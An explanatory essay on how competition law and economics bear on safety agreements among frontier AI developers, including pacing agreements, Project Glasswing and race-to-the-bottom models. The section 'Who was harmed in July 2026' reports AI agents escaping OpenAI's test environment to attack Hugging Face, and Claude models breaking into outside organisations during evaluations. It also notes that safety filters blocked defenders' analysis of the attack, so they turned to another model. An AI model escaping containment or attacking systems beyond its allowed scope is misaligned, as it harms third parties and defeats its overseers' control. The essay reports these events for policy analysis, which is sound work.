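# Who benefits from safety agreements between competing AI developers

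## What shared safety measures are and the competition rules they meet

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Some also cooperate on safety by warning each other about attackers and testing each other's models. In the autumn of 2026, several of their chief executives spoke in favour of slowing down together. A shared safety measure is any such practice that two or more competing developers adopt by agreement or understanding.

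Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits the agreements rivals may make. It exists mainly to protect their customers, who may pay more or get less when rivals stop competing. But a safety measure may protect people who aren't customers. For example, a cyberattack by a misbehaving model could shut down a hospital that has never bought anything from an AI company.

### The events of September 2026

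In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the software grading their work. The law firm Holland & Knight describes this in *AI Pacing Agreements* as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. In the same month 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

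On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up their phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly trained group of agents will attempt. Within 6 to 12 months, Amodei feared, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay contains a plan in three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

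- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei was not asking for a halt to training.

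Amodei expected legal trouble with the second step. He wrote that the government did not need to take part in the laboratories' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", in a passage quoted by the CBS News article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace, according to The Indian Express, in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman added that same Sunday that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the evaluators the next day but warned that a handful of entities must not control the technology. On Tuesday, OpenAI's policy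 chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Lehane compared the talks to airlines' decades of cooperation on safety (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules. But later that month, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

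Anthropic and OpenAI were probably talking about different things when they made seemingly contradictory statements about the waiver. Amodei wanted permission for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Lehane was describing talks that appear to concern cooperation on safety, not a broad agreement to slow or halt development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. A competition lawyer could think both are right, because the legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do.

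### The main kinds of measure

Before the essay, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield had examined this difficulty in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), which considers where 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies might conflict with European Union competition law. These range from outside audits and incident sharing to the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. Sharing an incident does almost no harm to a company's customers, while a promise to stop competing gives up the competition that the law protects. The measures that developers now practise or propose fall between these extremes, and five kinds matter most.

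Sharing threat information is the least contentious measure. A developer that catches a group using its model to write malicious code can send other developers technical traces that let them recognise the same group. In a 2014 policy statement on the equivalent practice in cybersecurity, American agencies said that companies were unlikely to face antitrust problems for exchanging threat signatures and defensive measures, as opposed to prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' briefing, recommends the statement as a model for AI but adds that it may not settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

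In joint testing, one developer examines another's model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts such testing among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk, but worries that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny alone may deter companies from it even where the benefit is clear. Testing public models reveals little commercial information, but testing before release is more delicate because a rival's staff learn what a product can do and perhaps when it is coming.

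A threshold is a level of capability, in designing pathogens for instance, at which a developer commits to add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold is common when several developers adopt the same one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own safety framework and set their own levels, although *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, describes them as publicly committed to common thresholds for releasing models. It also argues that a company that helps to set a threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model may go on sale. The September accord is closer in form to a common rule, but it covers how companies control and audit themselves and does not specify how capable a model may be.

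Restricted access means that developers supply a model only to selected users. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share sensitive technical information and get a model that is unavailable to anyone else. aicentral cites an analysis in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, which argued that the arrangement could break American antitrust law. Glasswing is an imperfect example of a shared measure, since Anthropic could have withheld its model on its own. The competition concern comes from the members' common terms. An agreement between two developers to keep similar models from the same class of users would be a clearer example and would carry more antitrust risk.

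Coordinated delay is an agreement between developers to postpone, slow or pause the training or release of models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) addressed the legality of such agreements in June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Holland & Knight use the term "pacing agreements" for commitments among frontier laboratories to slow capability growth until safety research catches up. Delay burdens customers more than other shared safety measures do, because they go without a better product for a time. It is also the measure that Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have most in mind.

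### What competition law forbids

The US Sherman Act of 1890, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the UK Competition Act 1998 all prohibit agreements between businesses that restrict competition. In the classic cases, rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers, or produce less so that prices rise.

Safety measures rarely involve prices, but a coordinated delay can still look like a familiar offence. Holland & Knight warns that opponents can characterise it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. AI developers compete largely by releasing better models, so if they agree to release them later, they give up part of that competition. Good motives do not change this, though they may affect whether the law excuses it.

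Under competition rules, an agreement can be an informal, unwritten understanding that each company will act in a certain way because the others will. A decision that a company takes alone is not an agreement, even when it has the same effect on customers. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI paused the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks in 2026. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after finishing an advanced model before using it in research on later ones. Subscribers may get new models later as a result, but a company is ordinarily free to delay its own work.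 The delays would count as coordinated if the two companies had agreed on the dates with each other.

Companies may also copy each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. Those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. This influence works through the labour market and involves no promises. Public promises made in response to each other are harder to classify. Altman's "we will do the same", about outside evaluators, might be imitation or acceptance of an offer. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four subscribers have sued, claiming that the September exchange was itself an agreement to slow down.

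A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, and it reduces the danger only a little because the rivals' models are still coming. An assurance that the others will slow down too would prevent the loss of customers and reduce the danger further. But that assurance also creates the legal risk, because it turns separate decisions into an agreement. Lawyers advise companies to define any collaboration narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it and continue making their own decisions (Mondaq). This advice is sound for sharing threat information and for most testing, but it is little help with an agreement to delay, which is meant to stop companies from deciding independently.

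### Buyers and the relevant market

To decide whether an agreement restricts competition, a court or agency first has to establish who competes with whom. It does this by defining a relevant market, the set of products and places within which it will measure the agreement's effects. The usual method is to imagine that a single company controlled all the products in a group and made a small but lasting price increase, such as 5 or 10 percent. If enough buyers would switch to products outside the group to make the increase unprofitable, the group is too narrow, and the investigator adds the nearest substitute and repeats the test. Someone who pays for Claude might well move to ChatGPT or Gemini, so those subscriptions probably belong in the same market. A bank that buys model access in bulk for its own software may have quite different alternatives, and so may belong to another market. The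 same reasoning applies to geography, so suppliers in another country count if buyers could realistically turn to them.

"Consumer" also has a technical sense, which is any customer, business or private person, for the products in the market. A hospital that pays for an AI model is a consumer in this sense, but a hospital that uses no AI model is not, even if it loses its records in a cyberattack.

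It is reasonable to begin with buyers because a price-fixing or output-limiting agreement directly hurts them, and they have no say in it. Economists can measure their losses in prices, sales and product quality. Almost any group of competitors could also name some worthy public purpose that their agreement serves. If a benefit to anyone were enough, judges would have to decide how much loss to one group a gain to another can justify, and many lawyers think elected legislatures should make such choices. For most products, counting only buyers leaves out little, because the people who pay for a better washing machine, for example, are also the ones who enjoy it. But safety from AI catastrophes also benefits people who don't buy AI products.

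### An example with invented figures

Suppose that four developers agree to delay a certain class of models by three months. In one country they have 100 million subscribers, each of whom pays the usual price for an older model and so loses $2 of value a month. The subscribers' loss is

100 million × $2 × 3 = $600 million.

Suppose also that the delay gives the developers time to fix a flaw, and that the repair lowers the chance of a worldwide loss of $400 billion by one percentage point. That loss is within the range Amodei suggested for an attack on the internet. The expected benefit, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by the change in its probability, is

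$400 billion × 0.01 = $4 billion.

A quarter of the worldwide loss would fall in the country, so a quarter of the expected benefit, or $1 billion, goes to its residents. The subscribers are 30% of residents, which implies a population of about 333 million. If the loss would fall evenly on residents, the subscribers' share of the benefit is 30% of $1 billion, or $300 million.

| Who benefits | Expected benefit |
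|---|---|
| Subscribers in the country | $300 million |
| Other residents of the country | $700 million |
| People in the rest of the world | $3 billion |
| Total | $4 billion |

The example favors the delay in some respects. It leaves out subscribers in other countries, who would also lose something by waiting, and it assumes that no developer outside the agreement releases a comparable model during the three months. It also treats the one percentage point as a lasting reduction, though a delay that fixed nothing might only postpone the same danger. That percentage point is by far the least certain number in the example. An economist could estimate the $2 from what subscribers pay and how they respond to new models, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the reduction. If the true reduction were a tenth as large, the worldwide benefit would be $400 million,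 less than the subscribers lose.

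## Harm to people who are not customers

Of the $4 billion in the example, $3.7 billion goes to people other than the subscribers. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to someone outside the transaction that causes it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes. A crash may injure both the driver who bought the car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian's injury is a negative externality of the sale, and the protection that pedestrians get from better brakes is a positive one.

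The same person can be a customer in one transaction and a third party to another. If a criminal uses one developer's model to steal from someone who subscribes to a rival's, the victim is an AI customer but had no part in the sale that gave the criminal access. When a developer tests a model in-house, there is no sale, so anyone harmed outside the company is a third party.

Competition law distinguishes people by whether they buy in the relevant market, and governments also consider where they live. These distinctions give three groups: the developers' customers in a country, the country's other residents, and people abroad. Residents who are not customers can still vote for regulation and sue in local courts. People abroad usually find both harder, and they depend partly on states' obligations to each other.

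Of the example's $4 billion benefit, 7.5% goes to subscribers, 17.5% to other residents and 75% to people abroad. The 100 million subscribers gain $300 million and the 233 million other residents gain $700 million, which is about $3 per person in both groups. But only the subscribers lose money from the delay, at $6 each, so they are $3 worse off overall. Counting more of the population as subscribers wouldn't change that, because each new one would also gain $3 and lose $6.

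### What a developer will spend on safety

The first dollars a developer spends on safety probably fix the worst problems, and later dollars achieve less. A developer that cares only about profit will stop when the last dollar brings in just a dollar, that is, when

gain to customers + reduction in expected liability = $1.

The gain to customers counts because people will pay more for a safer product. Expected liability is the compensation the developer might have to pay, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The three groups together would want the developer to continue until

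gain to customers + gain to other residents + gain to people abroad = $1.

Suppose the benefit of each dollar spent on safety is split among the groups in the same proportions as the $4 billion. A developer that recovers its customers' whole gain through higher prices, and expects no liability, receives 7.5 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. It stops spending when another dollar would prevent only $13.33 of harm, since 7.5% of $13.33 is $1. If it also expected to pay a tenth of everyone else's losses, it would receive 16.75 cents per dollar of harm prevented and would stop when another dollar prevented about $6 of harm. That is much better, but the three groups would still want it to keep spending until another dollar prevented only $1 of harm.

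It is generous to assume that a developer can recover its customers' whole gain from safety. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't inspect the safety of a complex AI model, any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, so they don't know how much extra to pay for it. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor way to find out when a failure might be catastrophic.

Liability is the most direct way to make a company pay for strangers' losses, but a company can't pay more than it and its insurers have. If a developer could pay at most $100 billion, a $400 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $100 billion one, and lowering the larger disaster's probability by one percentage point would save it at most $1 billion in expected liability instead of $4 billion. People not yet born can't sue at all, and Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a general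 loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for a court to assign to one company.

Reputation works mainly through people who can withhold something from the developer, such as customers, employees and investors, and a stranger has nothing to withhold. Regulation doesn't depend on what anyone will pay, so in principle it can require the amount of safety that all three groups would want. But a regulator has to know how dangerous a system is, which even its developer may not know, and a company may move to a country with looser rules.

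These calculations assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues also assume this for much of their argument, but they don't believe it and treat it as a kind of worst case. People who run AI companies may hold back a dangerous model because they don't want to hurt anyone.

### Who was harmed in July 2026

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July weren't working for a customer. Their main victim, Hugging Face, found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it advised its users to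 replace their access tokens.

OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and added a week later that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI's own customers did not lose data or service.

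Hugging Face used commercial frontier models, but the harm did not come through anything it had bought. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with those models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands, so the staff used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. Safeguards can therefore hinder outsiders as well as protect them.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). One organisation lost credentials, and the models got into a database with several hundred rows of its live data. Another was a security company that the model had not targeted. One of the company's scanners ran harmful software that the model had published, and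 the software ran on 15 real systems in all. The third was a company whose online application the model attacked after failing to reach its fictional target.

*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the victims learned of them in late July only because Anthropic had looked for them. This is a serious weakness in liability as a source of safety, because people who don't know about a loss won't claim for it. A developer's expected liability can therefore depend on its willingness to search its records and disclose what it finds.

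The damage was tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei fears. It is some evidence of who gets hurt, but not of how likely such a disaster is. It also resulted from a safety practice, since both companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities. An agreement to do more of this testing could put more people who are not customers at risk if the developers didn't also secure the tests.

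Both companies accepted some of the burden without waiting for a court order. OpenAI delayed training runs and accepted slower research, while Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. They may have acted out of conscience or concern for their reputations, or because they expected new rules. Lawmakers in Washington introduced two relevant bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One would set up testing of frontier models before deployment, and the other would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down.

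### Why careful developers may cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, argue that competition makes things worse than if each developer decided alone. If the first company to build a new kind of system gets the largest reward, the next a smaller one, and so on, a company can improve its expected place by spending less on safety and moving faster. Its rivals slip back, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once every company has done so, they are in roughly the places where they started, but with more dangerous systems.

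This is a collective action problem: everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Here "cooperating" means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Some invented payoffs for one of two developers show how it works:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 8 | 2 |

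Whatever the rival does, the developer gets 2 more by cutting corners. The rival is in the same position, so both cut corners and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 6 if neither had.

To see what would change their minds, let p be the probability, in the developer's estimation, that its rival will be careful. Call the payoffs in the top row a and b, and those in the bottom row c and d. The developer will be careful if

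p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality, one for each of its terms:

- High trust: each developer thinks the other will probably be careful (p is high).
- Shared upside: both do well if both are careful (a is high).
- Low exposure: a developer that is careful alone doesn't lose much (b is not too low).
- Low advantage: a developer that cuts corners alone doesn't gain much (c is low).
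- Shared downside: both do badly if both cut corners (d is low).

With the payoffs in the table, a developer does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival to be careful. If fines or lost customers reduce the payoff for being the only one to cut corners from 8 to 5, a developer will be careful when it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. If both developers also come to see that a race would end badly for them, so that d, the payoff when both cut corners, falls from 2 to 0.5, a chance above one-third is enough. Evidence about the danger can therefore make cooperation more likely without changing anyone's values.

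The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not in AI, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which are in a hurry too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm from their failures than AI developers do.

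### Whether an agreement would supply the missing safety

An agreement between competing developers may only partly restore the safety that competition weakens. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom as a collective action problem for developers if it leaves safety below both the social optimum and the level the developers would prefer. An agreement can raise safety to the level they would prefer, but it does not make them prefer the level that would be best for people who are not customers.

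In the earlier figures, a developer recovers 7.5 cents per dollar of harm prevented and expects no liability. Suppose that each dollar it spends on safety also slows it down, and that falling behind its competitors costs it another dollar. It will then stop when a further dollar of spending would prevent $26.67 of harm. If all the developers agree to spend the same amount, none of them falls behind, and they will continue until a further dollar would prevent $13.33 of harm. The agreement therefore prevents more harm, but the three groups would still want spending to continue until a further dollar would prevent only $1 of harm. This gap remains because the agreement removes the competitive disadvantage of spending on safety without making anyone pay for strangers' losses.

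An agreement may also lead the developers to take account of each other's losses. Suppose the disaster would reduce the value of each of the four companies by $20 billion. Lowering its probability by one percentage point is then worth $200 million to one company and $800 million to the four together, so they may jointly take precautions that none would take alone. The other $4 billion of benefit would still go to people who are not part of the agreement.

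Competition can also reward safety, because a developer with a visibly safer product may take customers from its rivals. Once every developer has agreed on the same level of safety, none can win customers by exceeding it. An agreement raises safety if it reduces the penalty for being slow more than it reduces this reward, and lowers safety if it does the opposite.

Economists have studied that reward in the case of environmental agreements. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, modelled two companies that first choose how much to invest in "sustainability", such as lower emissions or better living conditions for chickens, and then choose how much to produce. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product. The price of the first company's product is

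p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two companies' outputs, v₁ is the first company's level of sustainability, and a measures basic demand. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the products are closer substitutes. Reaching level v₁ costs the company rv₁²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the one before.

If the companies compete throughout, each chooses the level

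v = 4A / [r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4],

where A is a minus the cost of making one unit. If they agree on sustainability but still compete on output, the level is

v = 2A / [r(2 + γ)² − 2],

which is always lower. Setting A = 10, r = 2 and γ = 0.5, for illustration, gives these results for all four possible arrangements:

| What the companies agree on | Level of sustainability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 |
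| Sustainability only | 1.90 |
| Output only | 3.33 |
| Both | 2.00 |

Competition authorities have been most willing to consider agreements on sustainability alone, but these produce the least sustainability. When one company improves its product, it takes sales from its rival. Competing companies ignore that loss, but companies that maximise their joint profit take it into account, so both improve their products less. An agreement on output has the opposite effect, because companies that can't compete on quantity compete harder on quality.

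Schinkel and Spiegel's model leaves out people who don't buy the product. They argue that including them would only strengthen the case against sustainability agreements, because non-buyers also lose when investment falls. With output agreements, though, the interests of customers and non-buyers may differ. In *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) extended the model to cover effects on production costs and found that companies won't sign any output agreement that benefits customers, because it would be unprofitable. The output agreements they would sign still raise sustainability but don't benefit customers. With the figures above, sustainability rises by 23% while consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, falls by about 24%. A coordinated delay somewhat resembles an output agreement, and in the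 AI example it harms subscribers but benefits non-subscribers.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers €875 million for jointly restricting the development of AdBlue, a technology that reduces the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. Many of the people who breathe that exhaust didn't buy the cars. *When to give the green light to green agreements*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, uses the case to show that the danger of rivals agreeing to do less to reduce harm isn't just theoretical.

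### The argument over spillovers

The lawyer Maurits Dolmans thinks such models miss the main problem. In *Sustainability Agreements and Antitrust*, he argues that producers and consumers impose costs on society that prices leave out, and that a supplier who cleans up alone will lose sales to rivals who don't. Oxera gives the example of the supermarket chain Lidl, which tried selling only Fairtrade bananas in Germany and Switzerland in 2018 but brought the cheaper ones back after its competitors didn't follow.

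But a company that can't afford to go green alone may not want an agreement to do so with its competitors either. Oxera illustrates this with two companies that each earn 50 from "grey" products. If one goes green alone, it earns 25 and the other earns 60. If both go green and customers cover the full cost, both still earn 50, so even then they gain nothing. If customers cover only part of it, both earn 30. The companies may then blame competition law for preventing an agreement they wouldn't have signed anyway.

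Schinkel and his critics agree that the answer changes if there are large enough spillovers, meaning that one company's effort also benefits its rivals. In the 2017 model, let s be the amount by which a one-unit improvement by one company raises what customers will pay for the other's product. Agreeing on sustainability raises investment above the competitive level if s is greater than γ/2, which is 0.25 in the illustration. The benefit to the rival then outweighs the sales it loses. Oxera lists five possible sources of spillovers:

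- savings on shared costs
- the reputation of the whole industry
- companies that genuinely care about the outcome, including what their rivals do
- a threat to the existence of the companies themselves
- the wish to avoid clumsy regulation

Schinkel (2021), in *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, doubted that such spillovers are large in practice. Schinkel wrote that when one company cleans up, the others only look dirtier. Dolmans replied in a comment on the post that the best example was the threat climate change poses to business itself. Schinkel answered that companies can't be expected to take full account of problems so much bigger than they are.

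*Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm‐Based Preferences for Sustainability* (Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 2023) models buyers who care more about sustainability when they think other people do. Companies in the model will agree to introduce a sustainable product if they compete very little with each other and the product expands their combined market share enough. If competition is intense and the market would hardly grow, an agreement can keep the product from being introduced at all. Frontier AI developers compete intensely, so they meet the first of the two conditions for that outcome.

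In other ways AI fits the case for agreements better than deodorant or electricity does. Schinkel accepts that research has spillovers, because one company's inventions give others ideas. But he points out that going green mostly means adopting methods that companies already know, whereas much AI safety work is research. A published method for catching a misbehaving agent helps every developer, and a bad accident at one company may bring regulation on all of them. Some developers also seem to care what their rivals do, since Amodei's case for slowing down together makes little sense if only Anthropic's models matter. None of these models of green investment includes a race in which a company loses its place by being careful.

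An agreement therefore seems most likely to add safety where customers can't see the difference and rivals share the benefit, as with research on controlling agents or defences against a disaster that would ruin the developers too. Where customers can see the difference, as with a model that leaks their files, competition may do better, and developers could use a common standard as an excuse to do no more than it requires. Security during internal tests is a harder case because customers don't see it and most of the damage in July fell on companies that weren't developing frontier models. Developers might agree to improve it for fear of regulation, but they would have little reason of their own to spend as much as Hugging Face would want.

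## Which users and places a shared measure protects

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. If OpenAI and its rivals had agreed to seal their test environments properly, Hugging Face would have been safe without joining the agreement, paying for it or even knowing about it. Other measures protect only the organisations that a developer lets in. The "scope" of a measure therefore runs together four questions:

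- Which developers have joined it?
- Which models and activities does it cover?
- Who receives the protection?
- Where does it apply?

The people who pay for a measure can be quite different from the people it protects. In spring 2026, Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox web browser while testing Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The fixes protected anyone who installed the new version, in any country, and most of those people have probably never paid Anthropic for anything.

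### Public goods and club goods

A public good protects everyone, and its provider can't shut anybody out. A flood barrier keeps water out of every house behind it, whether or not the owner helped to pay. A club good, such as a private swimming pool, can also serve many people at once, but its provider can reserve it for members.

A model that refuses to help build a biological weapon provides a public good, because the developer can't limit the protection to its subscribers. The refusal protects people less if another developer's model will help instead. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is a club good, because the developer chooses who gets it. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, competitors exchange warnings about new ways to get round a model's safeguards, and these warnings are also a club good.

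A club good can turn into a public good. When a member finds a flaw in free software, the few people who know about it tell the volunteers who maintain the software, who write a patch that anyone can install. The flaw has to stay within the club at first because publishing it immediately, though more open, would also inform attackers and so protect fewer people. Some benefits never become public. One bank in Anthropic's programme used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which helped the bank and one of its customers.

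The main cases of 2025 and 2026 also differ in who made the decision, and only the Forum's agreement is plainly a joint decision by competitors.

| Measure | Who decided | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The member companies, jointly | Members |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic, with partners that accepted its terms | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
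| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government, by order | At first nobody, then about 100 US companies and some public bodies |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 approved customers |
| Secrecy about weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, in consultation with the US government | Some company staff and officials |

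### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It considered Mythos Preview too good at breaking into software for a general release, so it gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) include Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors. Anthropic promised all the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners would share what they learned with each other where they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

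One term of membership disadvantaged outsiders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Amodei that participants had signed non-disclosure agreements that barred them from telling other organisations about the flaws they found. A large hospital with access to Mythos, for example, couldn't have warned a smaller one running similar software. Anthropic then added exceptions for urgent threats, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). This allowed more people to benefit without a change to the model or the list of members.

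In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Choosing members this way makes sense if the aim is to protect non-members, because each repair reaches as many of them as possible. In October Anthropic moved the participants into a broader programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

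The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the launch that Anthropic claimed the whole software industry needed time to prepare. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards.

Each new member also adds a risk that someone steals or misuses the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting this happen and that these chances are independent. The probability that none of n organisations does so is

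0.999ⁿ,

which is 95% for 50 organisations, 82% for 200 and practically zero for 10,000. Yet Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A members' programme can't grow that large and remain a way of keeping the model from attackers. At some point the protection has to come from safeguards on the model itself, which in June Anthropic said it had yet to develop.

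How much did the head start help people outside the programme? The best evidence is Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose software anyone may use. These are its figures for serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, on 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious flaws, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
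| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% had patches. Anthropic gave three reasons: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement, and the maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

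Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, which left about 1,280 serious flaws known but unpatched. At the pace of the project's first six and a half weeks, maintainers would have taken about two years to patch them, much longer than the head start Anthropic expected. This projection is crude, and Anthropic expected the pace to rise, but it suggests that maintainers' time was scarcer than access to the model. Companies patched their own code faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available Claude model, though these flaws may have been less serious.

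In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since they would help attackers until users had installed the patches. But without them, outsiders can't check how much protection they are getting from a programme they can't join.

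The people left out may also be the worst defended. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that AI would be especially dangerous for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort, but automation makes them easier to attack (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). A small water company benefits when a Glasswing member repairs the operating system on its office computers, but it gets no help with an old control program that no member maintains. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

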